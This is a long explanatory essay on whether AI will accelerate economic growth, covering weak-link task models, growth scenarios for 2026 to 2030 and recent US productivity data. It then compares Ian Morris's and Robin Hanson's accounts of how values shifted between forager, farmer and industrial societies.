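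Research also requires judgement about what to do next. In an Anthropic experiment that The Next Web also describes, Claude matched human judgement about the next step in difficult research sessions 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Designing evaluations is part of AI research, so this is direct evidence that important parts of it still need people.

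Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is met when progress is twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much to research and AI is plausibly the cause. The company said in a financial filing that it might reach this threshold imminently. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the company has already reached it, and that a simple extrapolation predicts superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

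Whether the speedup compounds depends on how λ compares with β. We can't tell from a single doubling of the pace, because adding AI researchers speeds up progress at first even if growth later fades. Faster research has not yet sped up world economic growth. The IMF expects slightly slower growth in 2026 than it measured for 2025.

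## What could keep growth close to its present rate?

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, making Americans roughly twenty times richer. For most of that time the country has been at or near the technological frontier, so it had to grow mainly through new technology rather than by copying richer countries. If AI is like earlier inventions, growth may stay near 2%, even if machines take over a great deal of work.

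### 150 years of steady growth

Since 1870, Americans have adopted electricity, cars, antibiotics, computers, the internet and smartphones. None of these moved income far from its trend of 2% annual growth (Jones, *AI and Economic Growth*, 2025). Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) describes a thought experiment in which someone in 1970 learns that computing power is about to become 100 million times cheaper. Few people would have predicted that growth would stay the same.

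Jones argues that growth has stayed steady because ideas are getting harder to find. The gains from any one invention eventually run out, so the economy needed electricity, then engines, then semiconductors, just to keep growing at 2%. On this view, AI might be the next invention in the series, and without it growth would slow.

This record is good evidence that a technology can transform daily life and most industries without changing the growth rate. It is much weaker evidence about machines that could do every job, because each earlier invention left plenty of work that only people could do. Jones has studied the 2% line for his whole career, but he calls its continuation "the worst case scenario". He expects AI to change the economy profoundly over 25 years, though not necessarily over five.

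### Why unlimited software would add so little

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, explain the steady growth record with weak links, which are essential tasks that limit total output however cheap other tasks become. The idea comes from the O-ring theory of Kremer, whose population model is described above. He named it after the rubber seals that failed on the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, a failure that the shuttle's other parts could not make up for.

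In their model, people or machines can do any given task, and firms switch to machines once those are cheaper. In its simplest form, total output Y combines the amounts of all the tasks like this:

Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Jones and Tonetti set it below one, which makes the tasks complements. The formula is easiest to follow when σ is 0.5, because it then becomes:

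Y = 1 / (1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + …)

Suppose there are 50 tasks, and the economy produces 50 units of each. Every term is 1/50, so the terms add up to 1 and total output is 1. If one task becomes unlimited, its term falls to zero, the other 49 add up to 0.98, and output rises to 1.02. One task is 2% of this economy, about the share of software in US GDP, so unlimited software would make the US about 2% richer. If 49 of the tasks became unlimited, output would be 50, the number of units produced of the one remaining task.

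More generally, if tasks that account for a share s of GDP become unlimited and nothing else changes, GDP is multiplied by:

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

The table applies this formula to software, to half of all paid work (a rough stand-in for everything people do at a computer), and to nearly the whole economy.

| Elasticity σ | Software (2% of GDP) | Half of paid work (a third of GDP) | Tasks worth 95% of GDP |
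|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.009 times | 1.19 times | 3.6 times |
| 0.5 | 1.02 times | 1.5 times | 20 times |
| 0.75 | 1.06 times | 3.4 times | 8,000 times |
| 1 | infinite | infinite | infinite |

The well-known 2% figure for software assumes an elasticity of 0.5. Jones and Tonetti prefer 0.3, which gives less than 1%. The elasticity matters far more when AI can do a large part of all work. In that case, raising it from 0.3 to 0.75 turns a 19% gain into a more than threefold gain.

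The formula also omits any new work done by people whose computer work disappears. If they all moved into the remaining human jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the number of workers in those jobs would double. With an elasticity of 0.3, GDP would then rise by about 48% instead of 19%. That is still a one-off gain, equal to about 20 years of growth at 2%.

### Is the elasticity really that low?

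Economists have often estimated how easily machines as a whole replace workers as a whole. Jones and Tonetti cite a review that found an average elasticity of 0.3 and newer studies that found values between 0.4 and 0.7. In their model, σ must be lower than these estimates because firms can also respond to higher wages by automating more tasks.

They also note that the share of US business income that goes to computers rose to about 4.3% in the dot-com boom and has since fallen to 3.0%, although computers are now used almost everywhere. The price of computers fell faster than their quantity rose, as we'd expect if computing complements other tasks.

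Neither argument is conclusive. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) note in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* that estimates of the elasticity of substitution between tasks range from below one to above one. The computer evidence comes from machines that needed people to tell them what to do, so it may not apply to AI systems that increasingly work alone.

### How much past growth came from automation?

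Jones and Tonetti then estimated how much automation has contributed to US productivity, meaning output relative to the labour and capital used. They used ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one at different dates. By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, taking over about 1.7% of the tasks still done by people each year.

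In the model, automating a task does not raise productivity at first, because firms switch to a machine when it costs the same as the worker. Productivity rises afterwards because the machine keeps improving, while the worker hardly improves. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs.

If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, but the machines they already used had kept improving, the economy would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth between 1950 and 2023. Machines would have kept getting better at the same third of tasks, while the other two-thirds limited output.

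The 87% figure depends heavily on its assumptions. It falls to 57% if the elasticity is 0.1. If ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, the machines' advantage shrinks from 3.6 points to 0.1, leaving almost no advantage to explain. An earlier version of the paper, which Balsinde (2026) summarised in *Past Automation and Future AI*, attributed only about half of past growth to automation.

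If the accounting is roughly right, machines took over nearly half of all tasks in 73 years while growth stayed steady. More automation at the same pace would therefore probably not change growth much. But the same result suggests that automating tasks much faster would raise growth, since automation produced most of it.

### Slow and fast simulations

To project growth, Jones and Tonetti extended the model so that automation also speeds up research, which in turn speeds up automation. The case for explosive growth rests on this feedback, but in the model weak links slow it down.

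In the slower simulation, automation continues as it has in US private business since 1950. Growth rises only from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been at a constant growth rate. For the next 75 years, it makes almost no difference whether machines will eventually be able to do every task.

In the faster simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060. If people must always do 3% of the tasks, income stays finite, and growth eventually falls to a low rate set by how fast people improve.

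This simulation starts around 2020 with growth of 4.2% a year, but output in US businesses outside farming has grown by 2.7% a year since late 2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The date of 2060 is therefore better read as an illustration that even a growth explosion could take about 40 years than as a forecast.

Whether growth explodes in the long run depends on a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ, which measures how strongly each round of progress feeds the next. When the share of tasks that people do shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, Φ is roughly:

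Φ ≈ (0.5% + 1.43 · x) / 3%

Here x is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, 0.5% is how fast people improve at their own tasks, and 3% is the economy's initial growth rate. The factor 1.43 is 1/(1 − σ), with σ = 0.3. Growth settles at a steady rate if Φ is below 1 and explodes if it is above 1.

In the private business data, x is 1.7%, which puts Φ just below 1. Even in the slower simulation, growth therefore eventually rises from near 2% to about 19% a year. If x were above roughly 1.75%, growth would explode. ChatGPT's estimates of past automation are far too imprecise to distinguish 1.7% from 1.75%, so the model is much more informative about the next fifty years than about the far future.

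The results have also changed between versions of the paper, which carries a warning that its numbers may change. In the February 2026 version, infinite income was about two centuries away even with full automation. By May, the slides *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) showed a faster case in which growth reaches 13%, while the slower case had hardly changed.

Jones's essay of the same title, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), adds that weak links could bring the dangers of AI sooner than the benefits, because large gains require automating nearly every link, while breaking just one can do great damage. For example, someone could use an AI that is superhuman only at software to hack the financial system long before AI transforms the rest of the economy.

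### How fast will the last tasks go?

The most direct reply is that machines could take over the last human tasks much faster than past trends suggest. The blog Bayesian Investor predicts that robots will be able to do general physical work as well as a typical person by around 2030, and that the economy will grow at least 30% a year by 2040. It argues that a low elasticity holds growth back only while the scarce tasks need people. Once machines can do those tasks too, the economy can use its output to buy more of whatever is scarce.

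Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that are hard to automate include calming a confused patient with dementia at night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor thinks that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at any of these tasks that growth depends on. This personal forecast is based largely on trends in work done on computers, which are weak evidence of how soon a robot could rewire a house.

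*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey 2026) questions the model's treatment of invention, in which a single stock of ideas improves machines at every task according to a fixed pattern. When one task is holding up the whole economy, anyone who automates it can make a fortune, so inventors would probably concentrate on it. But strong incentives do not guarantee fast progress. Companies have had a strong incentive to build self-driving cars since the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles, yet more than twenty years later such cars still do only a small part of all driving.

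Coey's other objection is that the model has no digital workers whose numbers could grow through investment. It also doesn't separate ideas about AI from other ideas, so AI cannot improve itself faster than the rest of technology. These omissions bias the model towards slow growth. But Coey admits that suggesting extensions is far easier than building a model with them. Adding digital workers also would not remove bottlenecks in physical work.

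### Adoption, regulation and physical limits

Even when a machine can do a task, firms may take decades to use it well. Electricity did not raise factory output much until owners redesigned their factories around it, and computers required similar reorganisation. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* notes that earlier technological revolutions appeared in economic data years or decades late.

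AI seems to be spreading faster than personal computers and the internet did at comparable stages. The Richmond Fed cites surveys in which 55% of Americans reported using AI by August 2025 and 78% of businesses had adopted it in 2024. Businesses could also need to reorganise less for AI agents than they did for electric motors, if the agents can work through the same email and software as a remote employee.

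But although AI has gained users quickly, the share of work it is used for has grown slowly, and economic growth depends on that share. Korinek and colleagues cite a Census Bureau survey in which only 18% of US firms used AI in late 2025. They assume that in mid-2026 AI could help with 14% of the work in the economy and that people used it for a tenth of that, or 1.4% of all work.

Regulation can create weak links too. If the law requires a licensed doctor to approve each prescription, a human must do that task no matter what machines can do. Conversable Economist lists political change among the possible bottlenecks, and Jones mentions work "that we reserve for humans for whatever reason".

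Such rules would limit how rich an economy could become, but growth might still be high until the economy reached that limit. In the table above, making tasks worth 95% of GDP unlimited multiplies output by 3.6 at an elasticity of 0.3. If that took ten years, growth would average about 14% a year before the remaining 5% stopped it. Countries could also choose different rules, and those that allowed more automation would put pressure on the others. Bayesian Investor adds that an expanding industry may not need the protected work, such as care or sport.

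Shortages of energy, land and materials are harder to overcome, because AI cannot create more land, and power stations take time to build. At 30% growth a year, output would rise almost 14-fold in a decade, and energy supply would have to grow just as much unless the economy used much less energy per dollar of output. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, cite the view that growth from AI will stall if intelligence and physical inputs are complements, but they consider the extent to which this is true highly uncertain.

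Physical limits set a ceiling on output, but we don't know that it is close to today's level. Coal raised a similar ceiling for farming economies. Companies are already building on a huge scale. Wachter and Wachter report that five American technology firms invested $381 billion in 2025 and were expected to invest about $755 billion in 2026. Bayesian Investor thinks energy will probably become a bottleneck after 2030 but still expects very fast growth.

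### Three scenarios for 2026 to 2030

Korinek and colleagues combine several of these uncertainties in one model of the US economy, in a paper published by an institute of the AI developer Anthropic. They set the elasticity between tasks at 0.5 and vary how much work AI can do, how widely people use it and how much it helps.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
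| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP compared with no AI | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32% higher |
| Yearly GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The scenarios come without probabilities. In the extreme one, growth is far above anything the United States has seen since the Second World War, but only about half the 30% threshold for explosive growth. The result also depends on how quickly firms can add machines and buildings. GDP is 21% higher than without AI if adding them is hard, and 43% higher if it is very easy.

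Growth could be faster than in the extreme scenario. The model leaves out advances in robotics and much of the feedback between research and automation, so it cannot produce explosive growth. Faster research raises labour productivity by less than 1% in every scenario, which Korinek and colleagues say is probably too low. The model also leaves out financial crises and political conflict, which could reduce growth.

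Researchers surveyed 10,980 American adults about what AI would be able to do and how much people would use it. When they put the answers into a model, the median result was growth of 5.3% in 2030. People forecast much less growth when asked about it directly. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. The median forecast in every group was 2.5% a year.

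Experts in that study expected growth of only about 4% even if AI came to surpass people at many mental and physical tasks. They disagreed mostly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it would arrive, so faster progress in AI alone is unlikely to resolve their disagreement.

Investors seem to expect faster growth. Wachter and Wachter calculate that for technology firms' AI spending to pay off, productivity would have to rise enough to add a total of between 5 and 58 percentage points to GDP growth by 2030. The firms are betting on growth of this size, but they could be wrong. AI investment in 2026 was expected to reach 2.4% of GDP, well above the peak of about 1.5% in the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s.

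### The latest US figures

US GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second (Bureau of Economic Analysis, *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026*, 2026). A single quarter is weak evidence of the trend, because growth varies widely and estimates are revised. Growth was 0.1% in the first quarter of 2025, 4% in the second and 0.2% in the fourth (Brown, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, 2026). The first estimate for the third quarter of 2026 was 3.4%, 0.9 percentage points below the second estimate.

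Output per hour worked, or labour productivity, is a better guide to whether AI is making workers more productive.

| Period | Yearly growth in US labour productivity |
|---|---|
| 1947 to 2026 | 2.2% |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% |
| Late 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |
| Third quarter of 2026, annual rate | 4.9% |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics revised the last of these figures up from 3.6%. Productivity growth has risen since the 2010s, but only to its long-run average. AI may have contributed, although the current period began three years before ChatGPT came out.

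AI can also raise GDP without making anyone more productive, because a new data centre counts as output as soon as builders finish it. *U.S. economy races ahead with 3.4% growth in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) credits AI investment and consumer spending for the strong quarter. The Richmond Fed attributes nearly 92% of GDP growth in the first half of 2025 to AI investment, but Wachter and Wachter attribute about a fifth of the growth over the year to the end of 2025 to it.

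The share of business output that goes to workers fell to 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. This share falls in all three of Korinek and colleagues' scenarios, but it had already been declining for decades before modern AI.

The figures so far fit the modest scenario, but they don't rule out the other two. All three scenarios start from the same estimates of AI use in mid-2026, and almost all of the difference between them appears after 2027, so growth in 2028 and 2029 will be a much better test.

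## How did values differ between foragers, farmers and industrial societies?

To judge what people in a new economy might think right, we need to know how and why values changed when people took up farming, and again with industry. Hanson and the historian and archaeologist Ian Morris describe much the same changes, but they disagree about why modern people hold the values they do.

### Morris on energy and values

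Morris argues in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015) that a society's values depend on how it gets its energy. His measure is energy capture, the energy a society takes from its environment per person. People need about 2,000 kilocalories of food a day, and the rest of the energy goes to things like cooking, heating, animals, buildings and machines.

He compares attitudes to political hierarchy, wealth inequality, gender inequality and violence. The table describes his ratings in words, based on a summary of *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). The energy figures come from Kasabov's review of the book, and the rough shares of violent deaths come from LessWrong's review.

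| | Foragers | Farmers | Fossil-fuel users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy capture, kilocalories per person per day | 4,000 to 5,000 | 10,000 to 30,000 | up to 230,000 |
| Political hierarchy | against | in favour | against, at least in principle |
| Wealth inequality | against | in favour | tolerant within limits |
| Gender inequality | mildly tolerant | in favour | against |
| Violence | tolerant in some situations | less tolerant, except by rulers | strongly against |
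| Gini coefficient | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.25 to 0.35 |
| Deaths from violence | about 10% | about 5% | 1% to 2% (twentieth century) |

The Gini coefficient measures inequality, from 0 if everyone has the same to 1 if one person has everything. The figures for foragers and farmers are averages, but the one for fossil-fuel users is the range that Morris thinks an industrial society can best sustain, so they aren't strictly comparable. The last two rows show what happened rather than what people approved of.

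The energy figures are rough too. In *Prosperity in the Very Long Run* (2022), Morris traces the figure of 230,000 to the geoscientist Earl Cook, who published it for North America in 1971 without giving sources. When Morris gathered his own data for the past 16,000 years, he got similar numbers.

Morris's figures seem to conflict with De Long's estimates, in which farmers in 1750 had less than twice the income of foragers. One reason is that Morris tracks peak energy capture, while De Long estimates a world average. Morris also accepts that diets were typically no better in 1500 than in 4000 BCE. He thinks the gains were in houses and other goods, which he estimates roughly tripled over that time.

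Evidence about values is weaker still. Ancient foragers left no writing, and the foragers whom anthropologists have studied had already had contact with farmers and modern states. Farming societies left millions of texts, but a small elite wrote nearly all of them. Even in classical Athens, only about one person in ten could read. Much of what Morris says about peasants therefore comes from twentieth-century fieldwork.

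### One case from each era

The !Kung San of the Kalahari desert are a standard example of forager equality. The anthropologist Richard Lee found that when someone tried to take charge, the others mocked and bluntly criticized them, then ostracized them, and in extreme cases drove them into exile. Morris thinks such attitudes suited a life spent following wild food. A hunter who couldn't store a large kill lost little by sharing it, and might get a share of someone else's kill later. Anyone who resented a leader could camp elsewhere. In the interview *Ian Morris on what big-picture history teaches us* (Wiblin and Harris, 2022), Morris says that nobody could have run the France of Louis XIV as a foraging society in the Kalahari.

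Foragers were less equal where wild food was plentiful enough for them to settle, as on the Pacific coast of North America. Morris thinks these exceptions support his theory, because these foragers lived under conditions more like those of farmers.

The !Kung also show why forager violence is easy to miss. One ethnographer called them gentle, although their murder rate was about the same as Detroit's at the height of its crack epidemic. Suppose a band has 25 members who live 35 years on average, and one death in ten is violent. A killing would happen about once every 14 years, so an anthropologist who stayed for two years would probably not see one.

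Morris illustrates farming values with an old man he saw in 1982 in Assiros, a Greek village. The man was riding a donkey, and his wife was walking beside him under a heavy sack. When a student asked why she wasn't riding, the man replied that she didn't have a donkey. Morris admits that the man may have been joking. Greece had largely industrialised by then, so if the man did hold farming values, they had outlasted the farming economy.

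Morris explains this inequality by the demands of farm work. Ploughing and digging rewarded upper-body strength, while grinding grain, keeping a permanent house and raising more children kept women at home. Farmers, unlike foragers, also had land to pass on. Morris argues that men therefore cared much more about whether their heirs were their own children, and policed the sexual behaviour of wives and daughters.

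Morris gives a similar explanation for forced labour. Families with enough land preferred to work it themselves, and employers could seldom afford wages high enough to attract them, so rulers and large landowners used force instead. In classical Athens, as many as one person in three was a slave, and Aristotle taught that slavery was natural. Morris uses the term "Old Deal" for the belief that some people had a duty to command and others to obey. Even rebels usually accepted it. They complained that a particular king had broken the deal, and wanted a better one.

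Morris's main example from industrial societies is Britain's widening of the vote. By his figures, only a quarter to a third of men could vote before industrialisation. As more people grew rich from manufacturing, Britain gave more of them the vote, and Morris thinks each extension helped the country use its new energy. Letting women into paid work also enlarged the workforce, once machines had made strength less important and families had become smaller. Factory wages attracted free workers, which reduced the need for forced labour, and slaves and serfs could buy little of what factories made.

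Fossil fuels did not lead to democracy everywhere. The Soviet Union and Nazi Germany tried to run industrial economies from the top down. Morris concludes from their failure that liberal societies are usually better at running such economies, but his evidence is a handful of cases within one century.

### How an energy source could change morals

Morris argues that "each age gets the thought it needs", a slogan quoted in Pitetti's (2017) review of his book. In his account, a society's energy source limits how many people can live together and how densely. Population size and density then affect which ways of organising a society work best, and those ways of organising reward some values more than others. Societies with unsuitable values grow more slowly, lose wars or copy their neighbours. Over generations, people come to believe sincerely in the values that worked.

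Much of the shift from forager to farmer values may have come from farmers replacing foragers, rather than from foragers changing their minds. Farmers had more children than foragers and spread into their territory. Morris says that people in Britain today get only 10% to 20% of their DNA from the population that lived there before farming. When industry came, by contrast, the descendants of farmers adopted new values within a few generations.

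Morris has given different accounts of how strongly energy and values are linked. In the book, he writes that each way of capturing energy dictates a form of society. In the 2022 interview, he denies that energy determines the kind of society people have, and says that it sets the advantages and disadvantages of their choices. The weaker claim is easier to believe but less useful for forecasting, because we would have to know in advance which choices a new economy will reward.

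Other writers doubt that energy is the right cause to focus on. Brent Ranalli, for example, argues in *Fueling Value Change* (2016) that how a society is organised explains its values better than its energy does.

### Hanson on why farmers needed fear and religion

Hanson set out his theory in blog posts in 2010, five years before Morris's book. One of them, *Two Types of People* (reprinted in Panickssery's *Our Past*), describes two clusters of attitudes before saying who holds them. People in the first cluster travel more and work less. They are relaxed about sex and divorce, dislike bragging and inequality, and want everyone to have a say in group decisions. People in the second work longer at duller jobs and are more faithful to their spouses and communities. They care about honour, politeness and order, accept authority, and believe in powerful gods who punish wrongdoing.

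The first group are foragers and the second are farmers. Hanson thinks the same two clusters roughly match today's liberals and conservatives, and the attitudes of rich and poor countries in international surveys.

On this theory, farming went against human inclinations. People had evolved as foragers, and in ten thousand years their genes and culture only partly adapted to farming, so social pressure had to make them do what farming required. For example, a hungry farmer had to save seed for the next year's planting, even if his family wanted to eat it.

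Hanson describes two sources of this pressure. Religions whose gods were outraged by broken rules replaced vague beliefs about spirits, and denser settlements and larger social networks made it easier to threaten people with ostracism for specific acts. Both worked through fear, and worked best on people close to starvation, because a poor farmer shunned by the village might well die.

As industry made people richer, these threats became much weaker. Hanson thinks people then began to return to attitudes that felt more natural, except in schools and workplaces, where they put up with more orders and ranking than foragers would have accepted. He thinks they tolerate this because it produces the wealth that pays for everything else.

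In support, he quotes a review of more than 175 experiments, which reports that people hold more tightly to their own culture's norms after being reminded of death. This is only indirect evidence, because the experiments suggest that fear can strengthen norms people already have but can't show that fear turned foragers into farmers.

In 2017, Hanson revised his theory to put more weight on safety. He now thinks that when a band of foragers felt safe, they talked problems over and enforced shared rules together. When famine, enemies or a powerful bully threatened them, they relied more on strength and personal allies, and demanded more loyalty. In his view, people today favour open discussion and equality partly because wealth and peace make them feel safe. The revised theory implies that a rich society could become more farmer-like if it were frightened enough. The original theory, based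 mainly on wealth, did not clearly predict this.

Hanson tried to test the theory in *Staying Like Foragers* (2026). He asked three AI language models to list 100 Western cultural changes from each of four periods, and to judge whether each change was towards forager or farmer ways. Of the changes the models could classify, 37% were towards forager ways between 1400 and 1726. The share was 59% in one of the next two centuries, 65% in the other, and 89% between 1926 and 2026.

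This is weak evidence, because the same models chose the changes and scored them. They may also have learned common ideas about history, or even Hanson's own, from their training text. The drift was strongest in the century when incomes rose most, which fits Hanson's theory, but industry also spread furthest in that century, which fits Morris's theory about equally well.

### The dreamtime

In *This is the Dream Time*, Hanson calls the present a "dreamtime", a word he borrows from an English name for Aboriginal Australian beliefs about creation. He means a short and unusually rich period in which people can act on beliefs and values that are not adaptive. A behaviour is adaptive, in his sense, if it leads to more surviving descendants.

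For most of history, serious mistakes were dangerous. A forager who was wrong about which plants were safe could die. Today, someone can spend a fortune on useless treatments, or hold absurd political opinions, and still live a long, comfortable life. Hanson adds that knowledge has grown so fast that almost anything seems possible. Professional writers and artists are also far better at persuading us than anyone our ancestors met. Many of our instincts for impressing others evolved in small bands and serve us less well in a large, fast-changing world.

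Hanson's main example is the demographic transition, because modern people could afford to raise far more children than they do. He calls this one of our era's "delusions", but that confuses preferences with beliefs. Unlike a belief that a medicine works, a preference for two children over eight cannot be false, even if people with that preference leave fewer descendants.

Hanson expects the dreamtime to end because income cannot grow faster than population forever. Even if total income doubled just once a century, it would grow by a factor of about 10^3000 in a million years, while our galaxy has about 10^70 atoms. If groups that still have large families, such as the Hutterites, continue to do so, their descendants will eventually outnumber everyone else's, and income per person will fall back towards subsistence. Mistakes would then do serious harm again. The argument assumes that these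 groups keep their customs for a very long time and that no government limits births, an exception Hanson allows for.

### Do modern values help the economy, or does wealth pay for them?

Morris and Hanson both think that farmers were the exception, and that modern people resemble foragers more than they resemble the farmers most of them descend from. Both also think that competition spread farming values, and that the economy shaped values more than moral argument did. Hanson names Morris among the writers who have explored ideas related to his own.

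Morris and Hanson disagree about what sustains modern values. Morris argues that democracy and women's equality spread because they helped industrial societies use everyone's talents. Hanson sees many modern attitudes as luxuries that people adopted because wealth had removed the pressure to think otherwise. Either theory could explain why a factory owner would support letting women work, but Hanson's more easily explains a taste for long holidays or sympathy for wild animals.

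In Morris's theory, small families free women to work in an economy that needs their labor, while in Hanson's they are the clearest sign that modern people have stopped behaving adaptively. Both could be right, because small families can make a country richer while reducing the share of future people descended from its population.

Wiblin raised this disagreement in his interview with Morris, suggesting that competition between societies is weaker than it used to be. Australia, for instance, could bar women from working and become poorer without anyone invading it. Morris rejected this view, which is close to Hanson's, replying that competition doesn't have to be violent. He agreed that people can see the harm from bad choices and usually change their minds eventually. But a rich country can survive bad choices for much longer than a village on the edge of famine could. That gives Hanson's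 idea some support, though it doesn't show that any particular modern value is a luxury.

Morris's ratings also raise a problem for Hanson's idea that modern people are returning to forager values. Of the four attitudes Morris rates, only modern people's attitude to political hierarchy matches that of foragers. Modern people tolerate more wealth inequality than foragers did, which Hanson could explain as another concession to industry. But they are also more opposed to violence and gender inequality. Hanson could reply that foragers disapproved of violence within their own bands, even if they didn't always prevent it. The change in attitudes to women is harder to explain as a return to forager values.

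### What happens if incomes keep rising?

In *Forage vs Farm Future*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson predicts that rising incomes will bring more of the same changes for a while, including less war and cruelty, more sexual freedom and more respect for nature. But he expects people to keep accepting ranking at school and at work, as long as it produces wealth. In the extreme case, he imagines people wandering in bands through virtual forests while robots provide for them.

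Hanson expects the opposite in the long run, if competition continues. Forager attitudes would be no better suited to a strange new world than they were to farming. Farming societies used religion, honour and self-control to get people to do things that felt unnatural, and Hanson thinks these could serve that purpose again, perhaps among emulated minds. More recently, he has argued that weak competition is already letting harmful values spread.

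In Morris's theory, values depend on how people get their energy and which kind of society uses it best, not on income alone. If the economy went on rewarding free, educated and mobile workers, he would expect today's values to last. But he thinks energy capture is changing so quickly that these values may stop being useful fairly soon. In the interview, he says nobody knows whether democracies or authoritarian states will make better use of new technology, and he doesn't claim to know what the next values will be. He points out that most people in Britain 300 years ago would have been horrified by the moral views of their descendants.

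The table applies each theory to three simple cases.

| | Morris | Hanson |
|---|---|---|
| Incomes rise and the economy still needs most people's work | Today's values keep their advantage | Values drift further towards forager ways |
| Incomes rise but the economy no longer needs most people's work | Values change to suit the new economy, in an unknown direction | The drift continues while people feel rich and safe |
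| Incomes and energy use fall to farming levels | Farming values regain their advantage | Fear and religion regain their force, and farmer values return |

Advanced AI could bring about the middle case, where the theories differ most. If Hanson is right, people with large incomes could keep egalitarian values as long as the money lasted, even if those values no longer helped to produce anything. Under Morris's theory, societies that kept them would gradually lose ground to those that did not.

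## Did economic change cause the changes in values?

Both theories assume that the economy shaped people's values, but this could mean several things. The economy might limit values, because some attitudes do too much harm to a society that lives in a certain way. It might select among values, because people try out many and competition favours those that suit the economy. Or it might determine values, so that anyone who knew how a society got its food and fuel could work out what its members thought right.

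Morris has made all of these claims at different times. In his book's opening chapter, he describes his thesis as "energy capture determines values". Of these claims, only that one would let us predict the values of a new economy in any detail.

### The replies in Morris's own book

Morris's book includes replies by four critics, followed by his answers. Richard Seaford, a scholar of Greek literature, thought classical Athens was too important an exception for Morris to treat as a minor qualification. In Morris's theory, farmers approve of political hierarchy, but Athenian citizens governed themselves by vote. Morris argues that trading cities such as Athens and Venice drew in extra energy from abroad and so developed some modern values early.

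Ranalli points out that this doesn't explain how imported potash or spices turned into support for equality. He thinks trade itself is a better explanation, because it rewards initiative, lets people rise in society and requires laws that bind everyone. Still, Athens is only a partial exception, because it kept women out of politics and held many slaves, as Morris would expect of a farming society.

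Seaford also objected that Morris treats competition and efficiency, the ideals of modern capitalism, as the natural causes of all cultural change. He called the theory "closer to the ideas of our ruling class" than to the thought our age needs. Morris replied that critics of ideology are looking for a hidden manipulator who doesn't exist, and that people mostly follow common sense, by which he means the ability to learn from experience. But as Pitetti notes, Morris later equates common sense with embracing markets and wage labour, which somewhat supports Seaford's complaint. Seaford's objection doesn't show that the theory is false, but the theory's assumption needs evidence, because a ruling class could keep values that serve its own interests for centuries, even if they made the society as a whole poorer.

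Jonathan Spence, a historian of China, found "a certain blandness" in Morris's picture, which gives little sense of what life was like in any of these societies. Morris answered that all scholarship simplifies, and that the right amount depends on the question. This is a fair reply if the question is why eras differed on average, but a forecast also depends on how much societies within an era differed. Morris accepts that they differed a lot. In his interview with Wiblin and Harris, he describes the more than 1,000 Greek city-states as natural experiments. Athens and Sparta both lived by farming, but had very different politics, economies and relations between men and women.

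The novelist Margaret Atwood noticed that Morris had left out herders, and he conceded the point. The omission matters because herders prized toughness, loyalty and honour, and often conquered farmers. Ranalli lists Egypt, Mesopotamia, India and China among the places where herders became a ruling class. Many farming societies therefore had two sets of values, with the rulers much keener on hierarchy and violence than the farmers.

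Atwood's essay is mainly about how fragile the present energy system is and what would happen to human values if it collapsed. In one of Morris's two scenarios for the future, energy use does plummet, and the values of earlier eras return. But people who lost their electricity would not immediately acquire the skills, villages and customs of farmers, so his theory is a poor guide to the first generations after a collapse. Ranalli adds that Morris overlooks less dramatic possibilities, such as nuclear and renewable power keeping energy use near its present level.

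In *Eternal Values, Evolving Values, and the Value of the Self* (2015), the philosopher Christine Korsgaard separates the values a society holds from what is actually right, and argues that people can't treat their own values as mere adaptations. Suppose a peasant obeys his lord because he believes that obedience is a duty. If he learned that he believed this only because obedience raises the harvest, he might well stop obeying. Values can therefore help a society only if its members think there are better reasons for holding them than their usefulness.

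Morris thinks that philosophers who look for one perfect system of values are wasting their time. According to Ranalli, Morris regards the Taliban's values as wrong only because they are out of date. Morris also applies a test of justice proposed by the philosopher John Rawls, in which people choose a society without knowing their place in it, and argues that in a farming world they would choose hierarchy. Ranalli replies that this confuses the society most likely to win with the one people would want to join, since a society can last for centuries, as the Roman Empire did, and still be bad for the people it enslaves.

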